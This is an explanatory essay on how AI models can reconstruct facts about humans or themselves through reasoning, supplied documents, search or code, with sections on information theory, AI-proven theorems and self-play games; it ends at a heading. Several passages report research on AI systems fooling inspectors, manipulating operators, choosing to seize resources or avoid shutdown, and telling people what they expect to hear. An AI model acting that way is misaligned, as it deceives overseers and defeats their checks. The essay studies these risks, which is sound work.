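# Knowledge an AI model can reconstruct through reasoning, tools or search at inference time

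## What it means to say that a model lacks knowledge of humans or of itself

A large language model learns by predicting text, and in training its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) come to store many facts. Its stored knowledge is whatever it can state from those weights alone, without long reasoning, documents or tools. A model can also reconstruct facts it does not store by reasoning, reading, searching or computing at inference time, which is when someone is using the model rather than training it. The distinction matters for AI safety because several proposals depend on a model knowing little about people or about itself. A developer can limit what a model stores by filtering the training data, but limiting what it can work out afterwards is a separate task and probably a harder one.

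### Why anyone would want such a model

A human model is a system's internal representation of how people think, what they want or how they behave. Most safety research builds one into the system, because machines are usually taught what people want by learning from their approval or behaviour. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to be wary of this, two of which matter most.

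An AI system may be easier to audit if it has no model of human judgement. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and its developers first test it on made-up cities and find that the plans look good. If the system has no model of human judgement, this is decent evidence that the plans are good, since the system could not have tailored them to the inspectors. If it does have such a model, it may have optimised partly for their approval, and a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good plan. Kumar and Garrabrant described this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. The more mutual information the system's outputs share with the process that checks them, the less independent the check is. They compared the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They conceded that removing the human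 model does not remove the problem, because developers who keep rejecting flawed designs and rebuilding the system are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. But they thought this pressure was weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges as it works.

The other reason is that a good psychological model makes it much easier for a system to manipulate its operator, either by hiding an activity or by persuading the operator to accept it. Kumar and Garrabrant regarded a system that models people accurately as close, among possible designs, to one that manipulates them. An ordinary programming error could then do more damage. If a sign gets flipped in the objective, a system that scores puzzles pursues bad solutions, while a system that scores human satisfaction pursues misery. None of this has been measured. The audit argument seems stronger because it assumes only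 that the system optimises for approval, not that it has a hostile goal.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described such a design, called STEM AI. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and uses transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internals, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. STEM AI is a domain-restricted model, meaning that it works in one field while its developer keeps it from learning about other things. Hubinger hoped that it would be far less able to deceive people, but noted that a model reasoning only about permitted subjects could still build a second model that reasons about forbidden ones. STEM AI also cannot help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on not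 reasoning about people. It might therefore produce powerful technology, including better ways to build AI, without matching progress on making AI safe.

Hubinger left open whether restricted training could compete. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 working with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, whose training was not restricted in this way. A restricted model might do as well, but a developer who wants theorems has no obvious need to accept the restriction, so the case for it has to rest on safety.

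Some writers have argued for building AI that lacks knowledge of itself. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that is not allowed to model any mind in detail, including its programmers' minds and its own, but is still very good with material objects. A commenter doubted that anyone would give up so much ability for safety. Steven Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposed something less drastic: a system that learns to predict all the data on the internet but has no representation of itself in its model of the world. He argued that such a system would have no reason to preserve itself or deceive anyone, because it would not represent itself as something that has effects. A commenter accepted most of this but objected that nobody knows how to build such a system, or how to tell in advance whether a given system is one. A predictor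 whose answers change the world predicts better if it takes those changes into account.

The one relevant experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters and, for one of them, removed most text about AI systems. The removed text made up 9.30% of the main training data. In scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (such as seizing resources or avoiding shutdown), the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data lowered the rate further, to 9%. However, the filtering deliberately left basic knowledge of AI in place, and the scenarios measured what the models chose rather than what they could no longer say or infer.

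### How information about people gets in anyway

Kumar and Garrabrant raised the central difficulty with their own idea, which is that every task carries traces of its author. People use transit networks, so any useful specification of one describes when they travel and how long they will wait. Even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about its designer, and more if the designer adjusted it to represent a human problem.

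Human modelling therefore comes in degrees, so it is more useful to ask how much a system models humans than whether it does. The amount depends mostly on the task. Predicting how a protein folds requires almost no knowledge of people, while negotiating a contract requires a lot. It also depends on supervision, because a reviewer who comments on each step reveals more about human thinking than one who marks only final answers. But many researchers hope to keep a system's reasoning sound by commenting on each step, so a developer who wants a model ignorant of people may have to give up some of that oversight.

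In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) described a purer form of the same problem, asking how one could build a very good mathematician that never knew whether 333 is prime. The answer follows from basic arithmetic, so a developer could not delete it from one place. The system could add the digits to get 9, and a number whose digits sum to a multiple of nine is divisible by nine. It could also multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) and get 333 directly. To keep the system from knowing this one fact, the developer would have to damage the arithmetic related to it. Yudkowsky expected that a system pushed to predict everything around a forbidden subject would build something that was not technically a model of the subject but served the same purpose. He allowed that a partial exclusion might be enough for practical purposes, which fits the idea that a model can lack knowledge to different degrees.

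Paul Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers whether keeping a model ignorant of humans could make it answer questions honestly. Christiano worried that a model trained to answer honestly might instead learn to predict what a human would say, because that also earns a good score. If the model knew too little about humans to predict them, it might fall back on honesty. He thought this would probably fail. The environment is full of things people made, which show how their makers reason and which concepts come naturally to them, so the model would pick up usable knowledge without any text about psychology. The training questions and answers are also a sample of human thinking, and a model could use them to learn how to translate its own picture of the world into ours and then say what we would expect to hear.

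Both rested on a general objection, which he called "security through obscurity". The method hides a fixed set of facts from a learning system that grows more sophisticated, while the facts get no harder to find. He preferred methods that work even when the AI understands people well. He granted, though, that hiding information would defeat the particular failure arguments he had made elsewhere, and he was willing to return to the method if everything else failed.

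A comment under the post raises a problem with one way of verifying ignorance, in which a second system is trained to extract facts about humans from the model and its failure is taken as proof that the model lacks them. The developer has to restrict the second system's time or computation so that it doesn't learn the facts by itself, but a restricted system may miss knowledge that the model holds in disguised form. The result therefore depends on how much computation the second system gets.

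### Four routes from ignorance to an answer

This kind of leakage happens partly in training and partly at inference time. At inference time, a model can obtain a fact it does not store in four ways: reasoning in writing, reading supplied documents, searching the outside world and running code.

Written reasoning takes place in a scratchpad, text in which the model sets down intermediate steps before it answers. It helps with plain recall as well as with multi-step problems, so the border between stored and reconstructed knowledge is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined simple facts that require no chain of inference, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. When a model's weights encoded a fact that the model could not state directly, written reasoning recovered it in 40–65% of cases, compared with 5–15% for facts the weights did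 not encode. Across leading models, 10–20% of facts were accessible only through written reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) traced the effect to two causes. The extra tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word) give the model room to compute, whatever they spell out, and writing down related facts primes the right one. Writing down false facts makes a false answer more likely. A developer who has filtered out a subject can therefore wrongly conclude from a short-answer quiz that a fact is absent, when the weights encode it but the model cannot state it without reasoning first.

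A model needs less skill to use documents it is given. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared small language models answering from memory with the same models answering after reading a passage that contained the answer. On one standard question set, the passage multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest model and 1.9 for the largest. On another, it multiplied accuracy by 4.4 and 2.6. The models that had memorised least gained most in relative terms. Developers are most likely to give a model knowledge by accident in this way, because the files that come with a task are also documents.

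With search, nobody has to choose the right passage in advance. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a web search tool raised one small model's accuracy on French trivia from 0.47 to 0.79, but another's only from 0.51 to 0.63, possibly because the first wrote better queries. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, gave models a terminal and web access together. Every model improved, one by 29.9 points, but those that knew more beforehand still scored higher afterwards, presumably because stored knowledge helps a model decide what to look up. This mildly supports the case for keeping models ignorant of people, since a model that knows nothing about them may search for facts about them badly, at least at first.

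Code execution lets a model write a program and read the result. The program brings in no outside observations unless it can reach a network, but it can thoroughly analyse the data the model already has, for example by counting, sorting or fitting a curve to ten thousand records. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raise accuracy where a program can answer the question. In one set-up, accuracy on questions about molecules rose and fell with how often the model called the tool. A test in which the model did not call its tools therefore gives little evidence of what it could have found with them.

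### Stating the claim exactly

An absence claim is a statement that a model lacks some piece or kind of knowledge. An indexed absence claim adds the conditions under which it holds:

With inference budget B and toolset T, model M produces fact K with probability below ε.

A model M lacks knowledge K, relative to an inference budget B and a toolset T, if Pr(M produces K | B, T) < ε. B is the computation allowed for the task, counted in tokens, attempts, time or money. T is whatever the model may use besides its weights, and ε is a limit set in advance by whoever makes the claim. People disagree about whether a safety argument must always specify B and T, but specifying them at least shows the conditions under which the model was tested.

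A developer can test only a sample of a model's knowledge of humans, because that knowledge is an enormous collection of connected facts and skills. Testing self-knowledge is further complicated by the difference between knowing that a system exists and knowing that one is that system. Byrnes imagined an oracle that runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and reads in the news about an AI project on that machine. He argued that the oracle would know the project exists but would not conclude that it is the project, because no amount of third-person information yields a first-person view. Whether or not he is right, the two kinds of knowledge need separate tests. The wording of the question can also affect the results. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, giving models tools made comparisons between them more sensitive to phrasing, so a claim that rests on one phrasing is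 weak.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a mathematics model on theorems and proofs, plus just enough English to read a question, and asks it how long a human working day is. The developer accepts any whole number of hours from seven to nine as correct and sets ε at 20%.

Working alone and limited to a one-line answer, the model can only guess. If it picks a whole number from 1 to 24 at random, it will be right 3 times in 24, or 12.5% of the time. This is below the limit ε, so the claim that the model lacks the knowledge holds. If ε were 10%, the claim would fail even though the model would have no more knowledge, so ε must be set above the success rate of random guessing. Ten independent guesses would include a correct one about 74% of the time, so the budget must also count attempts.

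Next the developer allows a scratchpad of 20,000 tokens and supplies 3,000 problem files, each stamped with the date and time of its creation. The developer thinks of these files as mathematics. The model lists the times and finds that nearly all of them in each 24 hours fall within one stretch of about nine hours, with a thin patch in the middle, and that two days out of every seven have hardly any. It infers that something produces the problems on a regular cycle, and because the question mentions a human "working day", the nine-hour stretch is the obvious candidate. Subtracting the thin patch gives an answer of eight hours. If the model now reaches that answer 70% of the time, the claim that it lacks this knowledge fails for this token budget and toolset, even though nobody has changed its weights. The claim might have survived if the people writing the problems had lived in a dozen time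 zones, or if a script had stamped every file at midnight, because the files would not then have contained the pattern.

Finally, the developer turns on web search. The model finds the number with one query, which raises the probability to nearly 100%. The results also include labour laws, national averages and complaints about overtime, so the model has read a good deal about people that nobody asked it to find.

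## What more computation can add, and what it cannot

The mathematics model in that example inferred an eight-hour day from the timestamps on 3,000 files. A more powerful reasoner might have needed fewer, and people interested in AI safety have argued since at least 2008 about how few. If a strong enough reasoner could infer almost anything from very little data, filtering a model's training data would achieve little, because such a reasoner could reconstruct what was removed from what remained.

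### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued for this kind of inference in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). People on Earth receive a signal from an unknown source at one bit per second. After about five hours, they notice that it began to roughly repeat itself at the 16,385th bit. They divide it into groups of 32 bits. The first group differs from the second in 7 bits and from the 513th in 6, whereas two random groups would differ in about 16. Groups therefore resemble their neighbours in two directions, as the dots of a picture do, so everyone guesses that each group is a dot whose four 8-bit parts are colours. They revise the guess when they find that fewer bits change in one direction than in the other, which would not happen in a picture on an even grid. Although they still know nothing about the senders, the story's cryptographers and physicists work out something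 like Galileo's account of falling bodies from one or two frames.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He wrote that the theory was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but he thought the system would be considering it directly, and might do so from the first frame if that showed a bent blade of grass. The blogger titotal quoted this conclusion in order to dispute it in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

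Much of this argument's appeal comes from counting bits. Suppose someone could write general relativity as a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are 2^8,000 possible programs of that length, so the answers to 8,000 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would pick out the right one. One colour frame of a million pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 24 million bits, 3,000 times as many. On this view, human scientists needed centuries of observation because they used their evidence badly. Even Einstein did, though less than the others.

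But most of those bits are about something else, such as the mottling on the apple's skin or the noise in the camera's sensor. To predict pixels from a theory of gravity, the reasoner also has to describe a camera, a light source, an apple and a planet, which together may take more bits to describe than the physics.

If the camera takes 30 frames per second and each pixel covers one millimetre at the apple's distance, the apple falls g × Δt² = 9.81 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres, or 11 pixels, farther in each interval between frames than in the previous one. That makes the acceleration easy to see. An observer could guess Galileo's law of constant acceleration from three frames, but would need a fourth to test it, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly.

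The reasoner cannot work out the strength of gravity from the positions either, because they give only the number of apple-widths the apple falls per frame. An apple 8 centimetres wide, filmed at 30 frames per second, looks the same as an apple 8 metres wide filmed at 3 frames per second, because the second apple is 100 times as large and falls 100 times as far between frames. The reasoner would need some other clue to the scale, such as the way the grass bends.

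General relativity does much worse. At the Earth's surface its corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That comes to about 7 parts in 10 billion. Applied to the 11 millimetres above, the correction is less than a tenth of the width of an atom, and this camera resolves a millimetre. Write D for the frames, E for Einstein's theory and N for Newton's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives:

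P(E | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | N)] × [P(E) / P(N)]

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds are the same after watching the apple as before. A reasoner that prefers short descriptions will probably start out favoring Newton, since his law of gravity takes far fewer symbols, and the apple gives it no reason to switch. Some defenders of the claim reply that general relativity follows quite naturally from quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for particles. Even if it does, the reasoner would first need a reason to adopt quantum field theory, and three frames of an apple don't seem to supply one.

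So titotal's side has the stronger argument about evidence. Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that general relativity would be somewhere on the list, may well be true, but the apple would have little to do with it, because a reasoner with enough computation could have written the list before anyone switched on the webcam. If the reasoner gives the theory odds of one in a million, it does not know the theory in the sense that matters for an absence claim, because it would hardly ever give the theory as its answer.

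Computing a list of candidate theories in advance is still useful because it can reduce the amount of data a model needs later. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun, where Einstein's theory predicts that starlight bends by 1.75 seconds of arc and a Newtonian calculation gives about half that. A reasoner with both theories ready could choose between them using that one measurement. A developer therefore can't assume that a small leak of data will do no harm.

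### What no amount of computation can add

Information theory makes the limit exact. Let K be the fact in question, and let D be everything the model has to work with, including its weights, its instructions and any documents. The entropy H(K) measures, in bits, how uncertain K is to begin with, and H(K | D) measures how uncertain it remains to an ideal reasoner who has D. The Shannon information that D carries about K is the difference:

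I(K; D) = H(K) − H(K | D)

Now let A be an answer that the model computes from D. The data processing inequality is:

I(K; A) ≤ I(K; D), provided that A depends on K only through D.

Computation cannot increase the Shannon information that data D carry about a fact K. Anyone who has D could run the same computation and get the result A, so A contains no information about K that isn't already in D. This holds even if the model uses random numbers, as long as they are unrelated to K.

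A model that searches the web takes in new data, so D grows and the old ceiling no longer applies. The same is true when a user gives it a document. Using a scratchpad, or running a program without a network connection, does not change D.

If someone flips a fair coin and pockets it without looking, and the result leaves no trace in D, then I(K; D) = 0. The model will guess the result correctly half the time, whether it uses one token or a trillion.

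Facts are seldom hidden that well. Suppose two people had bet on the toss, and one person's mood afterwards matches the result 60% of the time. That trace carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the result. But a model that finds 100 such traces, each independently right 60% of the time, can take a majority vote and be correct about 97% of the time. The inequality still holds, because the 100 traces already contained the information. A larger budget helps a model gather faint traces, and facts about people tend to leave many of them.

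The factors of a large number are the opposite case. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes and completely determines them, so H(K | D) = 0 before any computation. One way to find them is to notice that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A 617-digit number, the size used to protect much internet traffic, also completely determines its factors, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to find them in a practical amount of time. The data processing inequality does not rule out finding them, and it does not indicate how much computation that would take.

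How much computation this takes depends on the methods available, which can improve. In November 2026, Google posted two papers on factoring by Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on its Gemini 4 model. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, one paper gives a randomised method with a proven running time of the same order that mathematicians had previously only assumed for the best practical method. The previous record for a proven bound of this kind dated from 1992. The new method does not speed up factoring in practice, because its running time contains a much larger constant. A practical improvement would have let people read old encrypted messages without any new data.

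### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Shannon information treats the factors and the number as equivalent, which is no help to someone who wants to know what a particular model could work out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reasoner's limits into account. They start from a set V of permitted predictors, for example every program that runs within a minute on a laptop. Each predictor f takes the data and returns a probability for every possible value of K. Its average surprise is the expected value of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a predictor that is confident and right has low surprise. Then:

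H_V(K | D) = the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve with D

I_V(D → K) = H_V(K | ∅) − H_V(K | D)

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor gets no data. The second quantity, the predictive V-information, measures how much D helps the best predictor in V. V must include predictors that ignore their data, so that having data never makes the best predictor worse. If V contains every possible predictor, however slow, V-information equals Shannon information.

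A 617-digit product of two random primes determines whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The two answers are about equally likely, so the product carries 1 bit of Shannon information about the answer. If V is the set of programs that run on a laptop in one minute, the V-information is close to 0, because as far as anyone knows, none of these programs does noticeably better than guessing. If a vastly larger machine factors the number and writes the two primes underneath, a laptop program can read the answer from the last two digits of the smaller prime, and the V-information rises to 1 bit. Computation has increased the V-information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase Shannon information. For the unrecorded coin toss, V-information is 0 whatever V is.

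The arrow in I_V(D → K) shows that usable information depends on direction. Two primes carry plenty of usable information about their product because multiplying them is easy, but the product carries hardly any about the primes.

If V contains only the predictors a model can implement with budget B and toolset T, V-information comes close to what an indexed absence claim is about. But V-information is defined by the best predictor in V, and testers can only test predictors that somebody has built. If those fail, a better one may still exist, so a measurement gives a lower bound on the usable information, while a developer making an absence claim needs an upper bound.

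More recently, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how much structure a limited observer can learn from a whole dataset. Of all the programs that can predict the dataset within a time limit, they chose the one that minimises the program's length plus the surprise that remains when it predicts the data. They called the length of that program the data's epiplexity, and the remaining surprise its time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is the part of the data that an observer with that much time can learn, and time-bounded entropy is the part that looks like noise to that observer.

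The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity. It looks like noise to any observer without the time to break the generator, even though a few lines of code produced it. Other short programs produce data with a great deal of epiplexity, such as some cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule. Some rules produce shapes that move and collide. An observer without the time to simulate every cell does better by learning about these shapes, which takes a longer program than the rule. Running a short rule can therefore create something worth learning, just as chess has short rules but good play takes much more to describe. A developer therefore cannot judge what a model might learn from a file by the length or simplicity of the program that produced it.

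### What a scratchpad changes

A scratchpad lets the model do more computation before it answers, but it adds nothing to D, so the limit set by the data processing inequality stays the same.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model that must immediately give a one-token answer can apply only that many layers to the problem, however long the problem is. If the model can write first, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it can take another sequential step with each token it writes.

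In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers without intermediate steps. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. Under these assumptions, they proved that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can compute anything such a transformer can. These circuits have a fixed depth, a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n, and gates that can check whether enough of their inputs are on. The class is fairly weak, good at counting and adding but apparently poor at long chains of dependent steps.

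Their second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), let the transformer write a number of tokens that depends on n. With about log n tokens, it gains only a little. With a number proportional to n, it can recognise every regular language, which covers any yes-or-no problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve by reading the input once. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs keep the assumption about precision and also assume that each position attends only to earlier ones, that attention spreads evenly over the best-matching positions, and that the layers use a slightly modified form of normalisation. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

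A small problem shows where the extra steps matter. Five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone swaps them by position. A model with a scratchpad can write down the row after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |
| 2 and 3 | C B E A D |
| 1 and 4 | A B E C D |

Cup A ends where it began, and C, D and E have changed places. Writing each line requires only the previous line and the next swap, so the work per line stays the same no matter how long the list is.

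A model that has to answer at once must combine the swaps inside its layers. It can use fewer layers than there are swaps by merging neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose hardest problems include the cup problem. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem at every length without intermediate steps.

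Twenty rounds of merging would handle a million swaps, and large models have more than twenty layers. So the theorem doesn't show that a given model will fail without a scratchpad on a list of any particular length, such as 50 swaps, but it is another reason to distrust a test that allows only one-line answers.

With a scratchpad of polynomial length, a transformer can compute what an ordinary computer can in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer, so a scratchpad probably won't let a model factor a 617-digit number unless somebody, or the model itself, discovers a better method.

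### Mathematics, where the axioms already fix the answer

Discoveries of that kind do happen, and a model needs the least outside data to make them in mathematics. If a statement has a proof from given axioms, a machine that lists every valid proof in order of length will eventually reach it without any observations. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and for those the search would never end. The rest require only computation, but the number of candidate proofs grows so quickly with length that nobody would find an interesting theorem by listing them.

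AI systems produced two striking examples at the end of 2026, both in number theory.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came first. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*: the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from what we would expect if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. In an equivalent version, all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line.

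Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, worked with Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it on November 20 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Checking the proof took about a day, while finding it had taken months. Similarly,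 factors are hard to find, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

Another Lean project from the same month shows why the method matters as well as the amount of computation. Its programmers verified the hypothesis by calculation, but only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted their figures of 240,000 hours of processor time and 66 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. The code is almost four times as long as Alpöge's proof, which covers every zero. More calculation would have raised the height but never covered every zero.

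Claude's training text surely contained the Riemann hypothesis, along with the view of most number theorists that it was probably true. If asked whether the hypothesis was true, Claude could have answered correctly from stored knowledge. The extra work supplied a proof, which no training text contained.

It also did not start from the axioms alone. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, as cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one in which two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics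 and AI, judged that the result seemed to need his expertise, unlike other recent results from AI. Human guidance counts as data in the sense used here, since each hint narrows the search. So this proof is weak evidence about what a model could do alone with a list of axioms.

Claude's earlier attempt at the same problem gives a better idea of how much computation is involved. In August 2026 someone at Anthropic asked it to try to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reported that as a by-product it produced a new partial result about the proportion of zeros that lie on the line. The work took 31 million output tokens over two sessions. All 650 ideas from the first session failed. In the second, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, wrote hundreds of programs and downloaded 54 research papers. A tester who had stopped after the first session would have reported that the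 model could not produce the result. Because Claude downloaded those papers, nobody can credit the result to computation alone.

Google DeepMind's proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture followed in the first days of December. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. In larger number systems called quadratic fields this can fail, and a finite object called the class group measures how badly. The elements of the class group that give the identity when five copies are combined form its 5-torsion subgroup. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 that the average size of this subgroup is 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields, one of the two main types. The size is always a power of 5, so if only 1 and 5 occurred, the subgroup would have size 5 in a quarter of the fields, since ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2.

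Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for the prime 3 in 1971. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explained that for 5 they could not show that the average stays below any fixed number. The best bound on the total size over fields up to a limit X, unchanged since 2000, grew slightly faster than X to the power 5/4, while a fixed average would require growth in proportion to X. An internal version of Gemini 4, running Cogentic and a second multi-agent system, proved in a 191-page paper that the average is exactly 2. Cogentic also wrote the Lean proof. The only human collaborator was the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reported that, according to the papers, Cogentic generated the arguments.

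Here too, the answer was published decades before the proof. A short quiz about the average size of the 5-torsion subgroup would have tested whether the model remembered a number from 1984, but not whether it could prove that number correct.

Other results suggest that models can sometimes do without expert guidance. According to 杨, Cogentic produced its factoring papers, and four others that Google posted at the same time, from the problem statements with no mathematician involved. Torres mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. These results show that a model can work out a fact at inference time that was missing from everything it had read, as long as what it had read determines that fact. They don't show that a model could rebuild mathematics from its axioms, because these systems had trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics.

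People are also bad at predicting how much computation a problem will take. At a dinner the evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years away from proving the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things, partly because an AI system had already proved a weaker version. A developer who claims that a model cannot derive some theorem "in practice" is making the same kind of forecast about what AI can prove.

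Hiding one theorem from a system that is good at the rest of mathematics is therefore difficult for the same reason as hiding whether 333 is prime, since the system could work it out. But the axioms of arithmetic do not determine how long people work, what day the week starts on, or any other human convention, so a model could not learn such facts by searching through proofs, however long it searched. It would have to get them from traces that people had left in its data, such as the 3,000 timestamps.

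## Game-playing systems trained without human games

Proof search cannot reveal a human convention, but some human habits are good ways of doing a job, and a machine that does the same job may arrive at them alone. Games help to distinguish these habits from conventions because a few systems have learned a game from its rules, using enormous amounts of computation and no records of human play. Most of that computation took place in training rather than at inference time, but the systems trained only on games they generated themselves, so they took in no more outside data than a very long session of reasoning would.

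### What the rules of Go were enough to supply

The company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program learned through self-play, meaning games against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network took in the board and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search guided by those outputs ran 1,600 simulations. The network then trained to match the search's choices and the game's final result, which improved the next round of searching. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

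Go players memorise joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered at least five that professionals commonly use: the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, the 5-3 point press, the attach and draw back, and the pincer 3-3 point. After 47 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals, but it later preferred a new variation. It learned about ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

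Silver and colleagues also measured how often the network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional had played. The match rate was 49.0% after three days of self-play and 51.3% for a larger network trained for 40 days, compared with 54.3% for a network trained on human games. Random guessing would hardly ever match on a board with 361 points, so most of what a network could learn about professional moves from human games was also available from the rules. The comparison probably understates what human records add, because the human games used for training were played by amateurs.

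DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that it started with no knowledge of the game except the rules. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside its network by fitting simple formulas that predicted each concept from the network's internal activity. One formula accounted for more than 75% of the variation in the scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gave to positions. Other formulas detected threats of checkmate, but some concepts, mostly about pawns, barely showed up. Finding a human-looking concept inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network was trained on human data.

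Four separate training runs of AlphaZero differed in one respect, which was how they replied to the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening. They split between two replies that are about equally good.

### Derivable and contingent facts

A fact about people is derivable from a task if it follows from the task and the assumption that people do the task well. It is contingent if people could have done otherwise while the task stayed the same. In the earlier notation, if D is a full description of the task, H(K | D) is close to zero for a derivable fact and stays large for a contingent one. For example, the fact that Go professionals play something like the small avalanche is roughly derivable, but their name for it is contingent.

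AlphaGo Zero derived the sequence of moves, but nothing in its training indicated that people play it, or that people exist. To infer anything about humans from its knowledge of good moves, it would also have needed the information that humans play Go well.

It could win without any contingent facts because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain this using equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. In such games, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds. When players have to cooperate, someone who follows a different equilibrium from everyone else may do very badly, like a driver on the wrong side of the road.

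### The arithmetic of a convention

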